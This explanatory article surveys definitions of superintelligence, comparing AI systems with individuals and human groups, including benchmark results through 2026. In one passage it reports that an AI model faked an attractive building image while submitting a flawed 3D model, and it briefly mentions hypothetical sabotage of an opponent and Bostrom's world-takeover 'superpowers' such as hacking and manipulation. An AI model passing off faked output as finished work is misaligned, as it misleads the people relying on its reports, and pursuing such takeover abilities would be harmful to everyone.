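# What "superintelligence" means: comparison with human groups and the dispute over infinite intelligence

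## What "superintelligence" means and what it is compared with

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intelligence far above the human level. In writing about artificial intelligence, the word, often shortened to ASI (artificial superintelligence), means a system that performs far better than humans at nearly all kinds of mental work. Nobody has built one as of December 2026. The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who described an "ultraintelligent machine" in the 1960s. The philosopher Nick Bostrom did the most to establish the current term, in a 1998 article and the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The word has since spread well beyond philosophy. Meta named a research division Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025, and campaigners want governments to ban the development of any such system.

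Calling a system superintelligent compares it with people. The comparison depends on whom the system must beat (the comparison class, which could be an ordinary person, the best person or a group), at how many kinds of task (the coverage), and by how much (the margin). In symbols, s(d) is the system's score in a domain d, h(d) is the comparison class's score there, and m(d) is the required margin. The system qualifies if s(d) ≥ h(d) + m(d) in at least a share c of all domains, where the coverage sets both c and the list of domains. Most definitions in circulation specify these choices with words like "far", "greatly" and "virtually", and disagreements start with how to interpret them.

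### From Good to the 2025 statement

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, set all three as high as they go for a comparison with individuals. Good's machine can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", so it beats even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. The passage in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* shows why Good wanted total coverage. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at all such activities can also design better machines than they can. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The argument needs much less than total coverage, though. A machine that wrote terrible poetry but designed machines better than every engineer would set off the same process, provided that good engineering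 does not depend on whatever makes for good poetry.

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) keeps the comparison with the best humans but slightly loosens the requirement to cover every field. It defines a superintelligence as "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Bostrom's examples of such fields are social skills, wisdom and creativity in science. Bostrom's mailing list message from the same year, *FAQ* (1998), has "greatly outperforms" instead of "much smarter than". This moves the definition from a property inside the system to its performance, which an outsider can check.

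Bostrom's 2014 book defines a superintelligence as a mind whose cognitive performance greatly exceeds that of humans "in virtually all domains of interest". Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, and many other writers have adopted this definition. The 1998 definition used the "best human brains" for comparison, but this one says only "humans", which could mean typical humans or the best ones. Later in the book, Bostrom offers a second wording that compares superintelligence with the "best current human minds" and covers only "many very general cognitive domains". He concedes that this is still vague.

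The best-known recent definition comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, which published a call in October 2025 to prohibit the development of superintelligence. *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) describes the target as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the institute's release for the launch, uses a looser definition, AI capable of "outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks". This version drops "significantly" and replaces "essentially all" with "most". A system that was slightly better than every human at 51 of 100 cognitive tasks, and useless at the other 49, would meet the release's definition but fall far short of the statement's.

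| Source | Comparison class | Coverage | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good, 1965 | any person, however clever | all intellectual activities | "far" |
| Bostrom, 1998 | the best human brains | practically every field | "much" |
| Bostrom's 2014 book | humans | virtually all domains of interest | "greatly" |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, 2025 | all humans | essentially all cognitive tasks | "significantly" |
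| Hardin, launch release | all humans | most cognitive tasks | none |

"All humans" is ambiguous. It could mean humanity pooled together, which leads to definitions based on groups and a much higher bar. It could also mean each person taken individually, and then the result depends on whether the comparison is made person by person or field by field. A system that does better than 99 people in 100 in every field is ahead of practically every individual in practically every field, because a randomly chosen person beats it, on average, in one field in a hundred. But the best person in each field still beats it. Bostrom's 1998 wording, on its natural reading, requires a system to beat the best person in every field, although no actual person is the best in all of them. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) say that a system at expert level,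 and no higher, across a broad set of tasks is arguably already a form of superintelligence. They reserve the name, however, for systems that outdo large groups of experts.

A numerical test for the margin can still leave its size unspecified. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) sorts tasks into families, scores an AI system and a panel of human experts under the same conditions, and divides the system's average lead in each family by the standard error of that lead. A result of about 2 or more counts as a win, and a superintelligence has to win in every family and meet other conditions, such as sustained self-improvement. But the standard error shrinks as the number of tasks grows. Suppose the lead varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 10 points. With 100 tasks the standard error is 1 point, so a lead of 2 points is enough. With 10,000 tasks a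 lead of 0.2 points is enough. The formula measures how sure one can be that a lead exists, but sets almost no minimum for its size. "Significantly" in the 2025 statement could likewise mean either statistically detectable or large, although a campaign text presumably intends the second, everyday meaning.

The lead can also take different forms. *Superintelligence 5*, a chapter summary for readers of Bostrom's book, distinguishes a system that does what a human does but faster, one that combines many smaller intellects, and one that can carry out intellectual tasks humans cannot manage in practice. Speed has a natural unit, so "ten times faster" is a clear margin, unlike "ten times better at general wisdom".

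### A ladder for a single domain

Some of this gets easier if one sets coverage aside and grades a machine in one domain, meaning one class of problems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since around 2000, proposed a ladder for the purpose. Yudkowsky, in *Superintelligent*, a wiki entry of 2016, has five rungs, which run as follows from the bottom:

- Subhuman: worse than most people.
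- Par-human: about level with most people, ahead in some places and behind in others.
- Weakly superhuman: ahead of most people every time, and ahead of every person most of the time.
- Strongly superhuman: ahead of everyone by a significant margin.
- Optimal: nobody and nothing could do better.

The lower levels compare a system with most people and the higher levels with all people, which leaves a gap between them. A strong club chess player, who beats nearly everyone but loses to grandmasters nearly every time, is better than par-human but less than weakly superhuman. *Levels of AGI*, by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, fills this gap with thresholds at the median, the 90th percentile and the 99th percentile of skilled adults. Its top level, as reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), requires a system to outperform 100%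 of humans but sets no margin, so a system that only just beats the champion reaches it.

Noughts and crosses illustrates the "optimal" rung. Two players can fill the board's nine squares in at most 362,880 orders, so a computer can check every possible game. The check shows that either player can always force a draw, and many children know how. No opponent, however intelligent, can do better than draw against someone who plays correctly. A machine could be better than people at exploiting mistakes, but it could never beat a careful adult.

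Read literally, Good's definition requires an ultraintelligent machine to far surpass people at all intellectual activities, including noughts and crosses. That is impossible, so there could never be an ultraintelligent machine. Yudkowsky's definition avoids the problem by requiring a system to be either strongly superhuman or at least optimal in every cognitive domain. Bostrom's "practically" and "virtually" and the 2025 statement's "essentially" also avoid it, but less precisely. The same problem arises in any task where people already come close to the performance ceiling, which is the best result any agent could achieve, however intelligent. If the best person scores 98 out of 100 on a test, nobody can beat that person by more than 2 points.

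Yudkowsky adds that the result holds only if the domain is limited to the game on paper. In a real match, a system with a strong goal of winning might sabotage the other player, because a player can do many more things in the world than on the grid.

### Calculators, chess engines and protein folding

A pocket calculator multiplies long numbers faster and more reliably than any person. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, rates AlphaFold's predictions as more accurate than those of the most capable scientists. Each of these systems is on one of the upper rungs of the ladder in its own domain, and the calculator is optimal within the limits of its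 display.

Hardly anyone calls calculators or protein-folding predictors superintelligent without a qualifier, but writers disagree about the qualifier. Sotos calls both "savants", meaning systems that greatly exceed human performance in only one or a few domains, and rejects the term "narrow superintelligence", arguing that it corrupts the original definition. According to *AI as IA* (2025), Bostrom is willing to speak of "domain-specific" superintelligences. Morris and colleagues classify AlphaFold and the chess engine Stockfish as superhuman and narrow, but put the calculator at level 0 because it is not AI. It is hard to see why being AI should matter if the definition depends only on performance.

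The calculator does not qualify as superintelligent because its coverage is too narrow, but coverage depends on how one counts domains. Arithmetic is a single domain on most lists. If each multiplication counted as a separate task, the calculator would outperform humans on an unlimited number of tasks and could come close to meeting a standard of "most cognitive tasks". The share c is therefore undefined until someone lists the domains and decides how finely to divide them. Authors make this choice differently. Bostrom counted fields in 1998 and "domains of interest" in 2014. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a reissue of an expert survey from the early 2010s, counted jobs. Its respondents judged how soon a machine might greatly surpass "every human in most professions". The popular *Superintelligence FAQ* uses only the phrase "much more intelligent than any human", so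 the list of domains depends on what "intelligent" covers.

The requirement to perform well across fields also rules out some very powerful candidates. Bostrom argued in 1998 that companies and the scientific community do not qualify as superintelligences, even though they do things no individual can. In Bostrom's view, they are not intellects, and in many fields they perform much worse than one human brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

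### Far ahead and far behind in 2026

The general-purpose AI systems of 2026 are harder to classify than a calculator, because they work in hundreds of domains and perform far better in some than in others. Genewein and colleagues report, among other examples, that OpenAI's models constructed a proof of finite-time blow-up for the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and that AI agents translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

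Medicine offers a more direct comparison, since people have worked through the same kind of case. MAI-DxO, short for Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, asks questions and orders tests before it settles on a diagnosis. King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, reported that it solved up to 85% of a set of published cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the 21 physicians, who averaged 20%, had restricted access to textbooks, imaging resources and colleagues, which doctors ordinarily use.

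A lead of about 65 percentage points is very large, but it is over generalists who were working without many of their usual aids. Doctors who could look things up and ask a colleague would do better, and we cannot tell from the 2025 figures how much of the lead would remain. Specialists would do better still. The best human brain on a rare blood disease belongs to a specialist in that disease, so the result does not show superiority over Bostrom's 1998 comparison class, even within medicine.

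Results on freelance work are very different. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety developed with Scale Labs, consists of 240 real projects worth $144,000 in total. They cover 3D modelling, architecture, video, audio, data analysis and web apps. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, human evaluators compare each AI submission with a paid professional's version, and an agent's score is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good. The best score was 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025 and had risen to 16.1% by July 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved the July score, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%.

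The top score rose more than sixfold in about eight months, but in July the best agent still fell short of the freelancer on about five projects in six. Some of the failures were odd by human standards. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building while its actual 3D model had flaws. The index compares each agent with one professional per project, so even a score of 100% would show only that an agent is as good as the freelancer every time. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reached a similar conclusion using different tasks. Six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's capabilities index, tried the actual work of Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

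Researchers call this kind of profile "jagged". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that it makes coverage figures misleading, because a system that exceeds human performance in 80 percent of domains may be very close to general ability or very far from it, depending on what the other 20 percent contain. Suppose a system is ahead in 80 domains out of 100, and each project draws on ten domains at random and fails if the system is behind in any of them. The system would have a little under a one in ten chance of completing a project. If the projects never drew on the weak domains, it would always succeed. Real projects do not draw on domains at random, and a small weakness does not always cause failure, but the example suggests how a model can be outstanding on separate tests and still produce unusable work.

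Sources differ on how many exceptions "virtually all domains" allows. Sotos illustrates a superintelligence with a chart in which the system beats humans in 17 of 20 domains, or 85%. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* allows no exceptions. The number of exceptions probably matters less than the reason for each. A system can qualify without beating people at noughts and crosses, because people already play it perfectly. It can perhaps also fall short in a few skills that nobody cares about, since Bostrom's definition refers to domains "of interest". It is hard to see how it could qualify while falling short in architecture, graphic design or delivering a finished job to a client, which are large parts of what people do for a living. On that reading, the systems of late 2026 do not qualify, whatever their results in mathematics and diagnosis.

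### AGI, consciousness and goals

Superintelligence is usually discussed alongside a lower threshold, artificial general intelligence (AGI). Genewein and colleagues define AGI as a system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks, while others require expert-level ability or include every task. Because AI systems are better at some tasks than others, a system whose weaker skills had just reached the median would already be far above it in its stronger ones. Genewein and colleagues therefore expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks.

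*The Relativity of AGI* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that "human" is an ill-defined standard because people differ so much in culture, schooling and access to tools. It adds that humans are not general in any formal sense, since their skills fit a narrow range of circumstances. It concludes that "human-level" is a sociological comparison and cannot support a theory.

This is a good point about AGI, because a median needs a population, and the median adult with a search engine performs differently from the median adult without one. It is a weaker objection to superintelligence, because a system that beats the best person in a field by a wide margin also beats the median person, whichever population is sampled. The point about tools still applies, as the objection to the MAI-DxO study shows. The point about generality does too, but Bostrom more or less concedes it with the phrase "domains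 of interest", since the list of domains is a human list. Unevenness doesn't make the idea of a threshold incoherent either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* observes that if AGI means performing all tasks at human expert level, then a jagged system has not reached it yet.

All of these thresholds concern what a system can do and leave open whether it has any experiences. Bostrom made this explicit in 1998 and added that the system could be a digital computer, an ensemble of networked computers or cultured brain tissue. He keeps both points in his 2014 book and acknowledges that consciousness might matter a great deal for moral questions about such a system.

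The definitions do not mention goals either. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that homing missiles behave as if they were motivated, which answers the assumption that a machine without feelings could not be motivated to do anything. He added that machines might turn out to feel pleasure and pain. Bostrom's 2014 book goes further with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that in principle almost any final goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence. If the thesis is right, knowing that a system is superintelligent reveals very little about what it would try to do. But planning and running long projects are among the things people do with their minds, so a system that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains must be able to pursue a long-term goal that somebody gives it. Whether it would also have lasting aims of its own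 depends on how its developers built and trained it.

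## Better than a group of people: which group, for how long, with what tools

Good's ultraintelligent machine only has to outperform people individually. Organisations have long done that in many kinds of work. *Are corporations superintelligent?* gives the examples of designing every part of a smartphone and selling coffee in thousands of places at once, which companies do and no individual could. If outperforming any one person were enough, a phone manufacturer would be superintelligent at making phones.

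AI also blurs the line between an individual and a group. A developer can run millions of copies of one trained model in parallel, and Genewein and colleagues point out that a single superintelligence might consist of such a collection. Comparing it with one person would be like comparing a workforce with one employee. Genewein and colleagues avoid having to decide what counts as one system by requiring a superintelligence to outperform large groups of human experts.

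Whether a system beats "a group" depends on how many people the group has, how long they work and what tools they use. Let h(d; N, t, T) be the group's score in a domain d, meaning the best result that up to N people can reach in time t with tools T. The score never falls as N grows, because 30,000 people can always leave the job to their best member, or to five who work well together. Genewein and colleagues allow for this by defining a "collective" as the best that a large, well-coordinated group from the whole human population could achieve, whether through its best individual or through a team of the ideal size. A superintelligence in their sense must therefore write better novels than the best novelist, because the group could leave the writing to her.

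### Thirty thousand experts for ten years

To make the bar for superintelligence more concrete, Genewein and colleagues imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, with the technology and cultural artefacts of 2010. In their account, a superintelligence would reliably outperform such groups and do the same tasks in less time, "say by a factor of 10 or more". They offer this as a rough minimum, and nobody could run the experiment.

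The group is about as large as an entire specialised research field or a large corporation, but no real field or company works like it. Researchers in a field spread themselves over thousands of questions and compete with one another. Real organisations are also slow. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of the American shop chain Target, which was probably much smarter than any individual at setting up procedures against theft, but perhaps took months or years to do it. When somebody steals chewing gum, one employee responds. The imagined experts all work on the same problem and lose nothing to bad management, so they are harder to beat than a real organisation of the same size.

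Suppose the group has 30,000 members. Ten years of work comes to 30,000 × 10 = 300,000 person-years, and a system that is ten times faster has to match that within one year. At 2,000 working hours a year, this is 600 million hours of expert labour. A year has 8,760 hours, so the system must do about 68,500 expert-hours of work every hour, running continuously. The same task would take one person 3,000 centuries. The Decoder's *OpenAI suggests your routine work is too mundane for you to notice how fast AI is advancing* quotes a blog post in which OpenAI admitted that it has no good way of thinking about AI that could finish work on which one person would spend centuries.

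Some of the most impressive AI results of 2026 look less impressive beside that figure. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI found, validated and drafted patches for nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Each flaw would let someone with limited access to a computer gain more control over it. A single security researcher probably couldn't match that. But the imagined group would have 300 person-years for each flaw, and would very probably find as many, even with the tools of 2010.

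Running more copies is not always enough to meet the speed requirement, although dividing person-years by years suggests that it is. Suppose that four of the ten years go on steps that have to happen one after another, such as designing each experiment after seeing the result of the last. Extra workers cannot shorten those four years, so even an unlimited number of copies thinking at human speed would miss the one-year deadline. Only faster thinking could help, and even that cannot shorten a medical trial that follows its patients for ten years. An experiment that nobody can simulate precisely enough has to run in real time, which Genewein and colleagues list among the fundamental limits on superintelligence. If the tenfold speed-up is read strictly, it is impossible for such tasks, as is beating a perfect player at noughts and crosses, so these tasks have to fall under the exceptions that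 "virtually all tasks" allows.

### Why the tools date from 2010

People become more capable as their technology and textbooks improve, so comparing a system with people as they are at any given moment sets a standard that rises over time. Genewein and colleagues consider the extreme case in which people may use whatever they can invent. People could then match a superintelligence on any task by building one and giving it the task, so no system could outperform them. Fixing the tools at 2010 rules this out, provided that the group could not build a superintelligence within its ten years, and Genewein and colleagues state that it could not.

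History gives them some support. From 2010 to 2020, far more than 30,000 people worked on chips and software, and by the end no one had built even a human-level general system. A perfectly coordinated group might have done better, but it would have needed to design the algorithms and most of the hardware itself.

The condition limits only the tools that the group starts with, though, and ten years is long enough to make new ones. DeepMind presented its breakthrough version of AlphaFold in late 2020, ten years after the cut-off. Its team was much smaller than 30,000, although it relied on chips that others had developed in the meantime. Thirty thousand experts working only on protein structures might well build something similar. A protein-folding system that easily outperforms biologists in a laboratory might therefore only match the group in the definition.

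Bostrom's 2014 book also ties its threshold for superintelligence to the early twenty-first century. Without a date, the term could describe people today. World population has grown at least a thousandfold since the Pleistocene, the epoch that ended with the last ice age, and Bostrom suggests that on that basis alone, one could regard present-day humanity as approaching superintelligence by Pleistocene standards.

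Fixing the comparison date makes the label less informative over time. If people in 2040 work with much better tools, a system could outperform the 2010 group and still be unremarkable by 2040 standards.

### A system to which people add nothing

Genewein and colleagues consider an alternative that needs no date. A system would count as superintelligent if it performed virtually identically alone and together with a large group of people. They call this the "human obsolescence" definition. Let S(A) be the system's score when it works alone, S(H) the group's score without it, and S(A+H) their score together. The condition is S(A+H) ≈ S(A). People who work with the system are free to ignore it, so S(A+H) can't be lower than S(H). Putting the two together,

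S(A) ≈ S(A+H) ≥ S(H),

which means that any system meeting the condition is at least about as good as the group, whatever tools the group has.

A system can outperform the group long before people have nothing left to add. It might do better overall but be weak at five steps out of a hundred, and then it gains from letting people handle those five. Genewein and colleagues think the gap between the two points could be large, because people who use AI themselves may keep contributing far into the superintelligent range. This is one reason they set the definition aside.

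They also worry that it invites a mistake, because even if people could no longer contribute any thinking, they would still be needed to get things from the system that people find useful and worthwhile. A system that designs houses better than any architect still has to find out whether the family wants a bath or a shower. Asking them improves the house, so S(A+H) is higher than S(A), although the family supplied a preference and no skill. This is a fair complaint about the word "obsolescence", but it seems less damaging to the test, since one could give the system the family's wishes at the start. The better reason for rejecting the test is how high it sets the bar.

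### All of humanity

Bostrom's 2014 book uses a larger comparison group. It defines two baselines, both fixed at 2014 levels. The "human baseline" is a representative adult with the information sources and technological aids available in developed countries, and the "civilization baseline" is the combined intellectual capability of all of humanity. "Strong superintelligence" is a level vastly greater than the civilization baseline.

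Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who researches AI, used the same comparison in September 2026. In CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, he asked people to imagine an AI, or a massive cluster of AIs, "smarter than all of humanity together, than all 8 billion of us", and said, "That would certainly count." His example is clearly enough to qualify as superintelligence, but it leaves the minimum open. The comparison can also be between two groups, since the AIs in a cluster count together.

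Humanity lives through 300,000 person-years in about 20 minutes, but how much the bar rises when the group grows from 30,000 people to 8 billion depends on the task. Eight billion people cannot collaborate on one proof, and most of them would be no help with it, so the best group is probably a small team and adding more people helps little. For work that divides easily, like transcribing recordings or labelling photographs, every additional person adds output. A system could therefore outdo all of humanity at mathematics well before it had enough computers to do the same at transcription.

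Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) object in *Unsocial Intelligence* that humanity's collective intelligence seems "difficult, if not impossible, to operationalize", that is, to turn into something measurable. This is hard to dispute, and it also applies to 30,000 perfectly coordinated experts, though for the smaller group one can at least make estimates from real projects and research fields. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also regard the choice between individuals and collectives as a choice of values, because it affects what developers try to build.

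The right comparison may also depend on its purpose. Bostrom's book discusses "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world, such as hacking, strategic planning and social manipulation. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a summary for readers of the book, an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. That includes other AI systems and the newest tools. Limiting the comparison to the technology of a fixed date, such as 2010, would make no sense for this purpose, because defenders would use whatever they had.

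### People who have AI themselves

OpenAI's definition of superintelligence depends more on the tools people have than on how many people there are. In April 2026 the company published policy proposals titled *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*. Smith, in *OpenAI Publishes 'Intelligence Age' Policy Blueprint for Superintelligence Transition*, quotes its definition of superintelligence as AI systems "capable of outperforming the smartest humans even when they are assisted by AI". The Decoder gives almost the same wording.

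Other reports on the same paper changed who the AI is compared with. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a 'New Deal'*, leaves out the AI assistance and describes systems that can outperform the smartest humans. *OpenAI unveils New Deal blueprint for superintelligence* describes AI that outperforms "the collective brilliance of humanity". Depending on the source, a reader could think superintelligence means a system that beats a brilliant person working alone, a brilliant person using AI, or everybody on Earth.

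The phrase "assisted by AI" leaves open which AI people can use. If it is the system under test, the smartest humans can copy its answers, so they never have to do worse than it does, and it can at best tie with them. The test then becomes the "people add nothing" definition. If it is last year's model, the new system passes if a year of progress in AI is worth more than everything the people contribute. That is a reasonable thing to test, but the result depends on how fast AI is improving. If AI improved very slowly, the new system could pass only if people contributed almost nothing. Genewein and colleagues avoid both problems by fixing the tools as of 2010.

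According to Fortune (2025), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the German newspaper Die Welt that AI might plausibly, in another couple of years, make scientific discoveries "that humans cannot make on their own", and that this would start to feel like superintelligence. "On their own" means without AI, and perhaps without computers. If it means without computers, the bar is quite low. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases that they could not have checked by hand. Altman presumably means discoveries where the AI supplies the ideas as well as the labour.

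Windows Central's *Sam Altman predicts superintelligence will trigger a 10x surge in technological breakthroughs* reports a test that doesn't compare a system with any group. Altman said that if the world made ten years' worth of scientific and technological progress every year, it would feel as though superintelligence had arrived. The factor of ten matches the speed-up in Genewein and colleagues' definition, but Altman applies it to the output of the whole world, people included. Millions of scientists with good but unremarkable assistants might reach that rate even if no single system outperformed a group.

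| Test | People | Working time | Tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert group | tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts | ten years | those of 2010 |
| People add nothing | a large group | unspecified | the system itself |
| Civilization baseline | all of humanity | unspecified | those of 2014 |
| Assisted people | the smartest humans | unspecified | AI, version unspecified |

A system can pass Google DeepMind's expert-group test and fail OpenAI's, or the reverse. A system that does 400,000 person-years of expert work in a year, with results a little better than the 2010 group's, passes the expert-group test. But a few brilliant chemists, using their own knowledge of which reactions tend to go wrong and an AI assistant nearly as good as the system, may well beat it at chemistry. If the same happens in most fields, the system fails OpenAI's test. A different system might beat any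 one person with any existing assistant, on every task that one person can take on, and yet do only as much work as a thousand people. That system fails the expert-group test but passes OpenAI's, if "the smartest humans" means the smartest humans one at a time.

### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom's 2014 book defines three forms of superintelligence, each a way to beat a large group: thinking faster, having more members or thinking better.

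A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but faster by something like multiple orders of magnitude. Bostrom calculates that a mind running at 10,000 times human speed could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The result also depends on whose intellect is sped up. Pablo, in the wiki entry *Speed superintelligence*, assumes a typical human mind, which would make the system a fast but otherwise ordinary thinker.

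Bostrom defines a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing thinking system across a wide range of general domains. A 50% increase in world population would not come close to meeting this standard.

A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom describes its intelligence as at least as far above ours as ours is above that of elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees. Numbers and speed alone don't explain the gap between people and chimpanzees, since no number of chimpanzees, however well trained, would develop a complex language.

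Each form suits different work. Speed helps with long chains of steps that must happen in order, and more workers help with jobs that split into parts. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. Someone working at ten times normal speed would find it ten times faster, but ten people searching in parallel would be only a bit faster than one. Quality matters most for problems whose parts all depend on one another, where nobody can check a partial solution separately.

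An ordinary expert copied a million times and run nonstop at ten times human speed would do about 44 million person-years of work a year, since each copy would work 87,600 hours, or about 44 person-years. That is nearly 150 times the 300,000 person-years in the expert-group test. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than a person, would collectively fall short of superintelligence.

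Copies can also share what they learn almost at once, and a copy in charge could communicate directly with every other copy, so they would need fewer layers of management than a human workforce. Bostrom adds that copies with the same goal would avoid many of the conflicts that slow down human groups.

The strongest argument against counting the copies is that numbers may not make up for talent in producing new ideas. *Are corporations superintelligent?* suggests that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity, where Einstein succeeded. Bostrom similarly doubts that an office building full of hack writers could produce a novel equal to *In Search of Lost Time*. Unlike the copies, the human group in the expert-group test is recruited from the whole population, so it includes an Einstein if one is available.

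Bostrom also imagines MegaEarth, a planet with our technology and a million times our population. If a scientist of Newton's or Einstein's calibre is born once in every 10 billion people, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them living at once, and Bostrom counts its civilisation as a collective superintelligence. Much of its advantage comes from variation, since some people in so large a population will be extraordinary, whereas a million copies of one ordinary expert would supply labour without that variation.

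Making many attempts can sometimes compensate for this. If each copy has probability p of having the crucial idea, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n copies succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a one-in-a-million chance each, at least one of a million copies succeeds about 63% of the time, and at least one of ten million almost always does. But copies of one model may all go wrong in the same way, in which case a million attempts are little better than one. Somebody also has to recognise the good idea among the failures. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof, but a new physical theory needs a judge, and judges no more capable than the copies might reject it. Genewein and colleagues leave open how much near-identical AI systems can gain from working together, given that human groups owe much of their success to diversity and specialisation.

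In principle, speed alone could replace quality, because a patient person with pencil and paper can carry out the steps of any computer program, including a superintelligent one. In practice this is useless, because a large language model performs something like a trillion arithmetic operations per word, which would take a person about 32,000 years at one operation a second. Even a millionfold speed-up leaves more than eleven days per word, and the person would already need to have the program. Bostrom distinguishes direct from indirect reach. Any of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually build the others, so their indirect reach is equal, but their direct reach may differ greatly.

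So the million copies probably count as superintelligent on most tasks, but they could fall short on problems that nobody can divide up and whose solutions are hard to recognise. People who accept all of the arithmetic can still disagree about whether those problems are a negligible exception or the most important part of science.

### Estimates and plans that nobody can improve on

Yudkowsky's test is that a superintelligence should be efficient relative to humans, meaning that no person or group of any size can reliably improve on the system's estimates or plans.

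Yudkowsky explains this with the stock market. If everybody could work out in January that Microsoft's shares would rise 20% by July, investors would buy them immediately and push up the price until most of the gain had gone. So it is very implausible that someone without private information could reliably predict such a rise, even though shares do sometimes rise 20% in six months and the January price may turn out to be badly wrong. Yudkowsky thinks knowing better than a superintelligence would be at least as implausible.

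Another of Yudkowsky's examples is estimating the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun, which is around 10⁵⁷. A superintelligence may get the number wrong, but people should not be able to say that its estimate is probably 10% too low because hydrogen atoms are light, since it would have taken that into account. If x is the true number and x̂ is the system's estimate, the expected value of x − x̂ is zero given everything people know, including x̂.

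The same goes for plans. Suppose someone claims that a superintelligence with a goal U would follow plan π₀. If we can see another plan π₁ that would serve U better, so that E[U | π₁] > E[U | π₀], this refutes the claim by default. For example, we should not expect a superintelligence that wants only money to leave its savings in an account paying 1% when an equally safe one pays 4%. It may not choose the 4% account either, because there may be an even better option that we have not thought of.

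This test works well for tasks that people already do perfectly. Nobody can improve on perfect play at noughts and crosses, so a machine that plays perfectly is efficient there without having to beat anyone. Unlike the group tests, it also identifies systems that are far better than people on average but still make errors people can correct. A weather model might be more accurate than every forecaster and yet predict temperatures two degrees too low whenever there is snow on the ground, so anyone who notices can beat it by adding two degrees. Something similar happened in Go in 2023, when the American amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a program much stronger than any human in normal play, using a weakness that another program had found. In this respect, efficiency is close to the "people add nothing" definition, applied to one judgement at a time.

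The test doesn't measure how far ahead a system is. Even a child can make an efficient forecast for a fair coin by giving heads a 50% chance. Two systems might both be efficient about the Sun, even if one is typically off by 30% and the other by 0.1%, as long as people can't tell whether either one's estimate is too high or too low. Efficiency in one domain also doesn't show general ability. Share prices are close to efficient, at least relative to ordinary investors, but the stock market can't do unrelated tasks such as writing a letter.

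It is also much easier to show that a system fails the test than that it passes. One reliable correction proves that a system is not efficient, but a failure to find one may only mean that people have not looked hard enough. A failed search by three researchers over a week is much weaker evidence than one by 30,000 experts over ten years, so the group's size and time still matter when applying the test. Its tools matter too. Pelrine needed another program to find the weakness, and a group that could build an equally good system could presumably match any estimate.

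Judging a plan also requires knowing its goal. A chess program that gives away its queen for nothing may be playing badly, or its owner may have told it to let a child win.

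## How human groups perform, and how AI compares with them

A definition that compares a system with a group needs a score for the group. Genewein and colleagues use the best result a large group could reach if it were perfectly organised, but a real group has to choose how to work. It can leave the job to its best member, vote on the answer or divide the work, and the same people can score very differently depending on the method.

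### Three ways to get an answer out of a group

If ability at a task follows a bell curve, about one person in six scores more than one standard deviation above the average, and one in 44 scores more than two. Under the same assumption, the chance that 24 people picked at random all score below x is Φ(x)²⁴, where Φ(x) is the share of people who score below x. The top scorer of the 24 would then average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, or an IQ of about 129 on a scale where a standard deviation is 15 points. The best of 8 billion people would average about 6.4 standard deviations above the mean, or an IQ of about 196.

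Adding people to a group helps less as the group grows. Going from 10 people to 100 raises the expected best score by about 1 standard deviation, but going from 1 billion to 10 billion raises it by less than 0.4. These figures hold only if scores follow a bell curve far beyond the range where anyone has tested it, and if the group knows who its best member is. A group that picks a member at random does no better, on average, than one person working alone.

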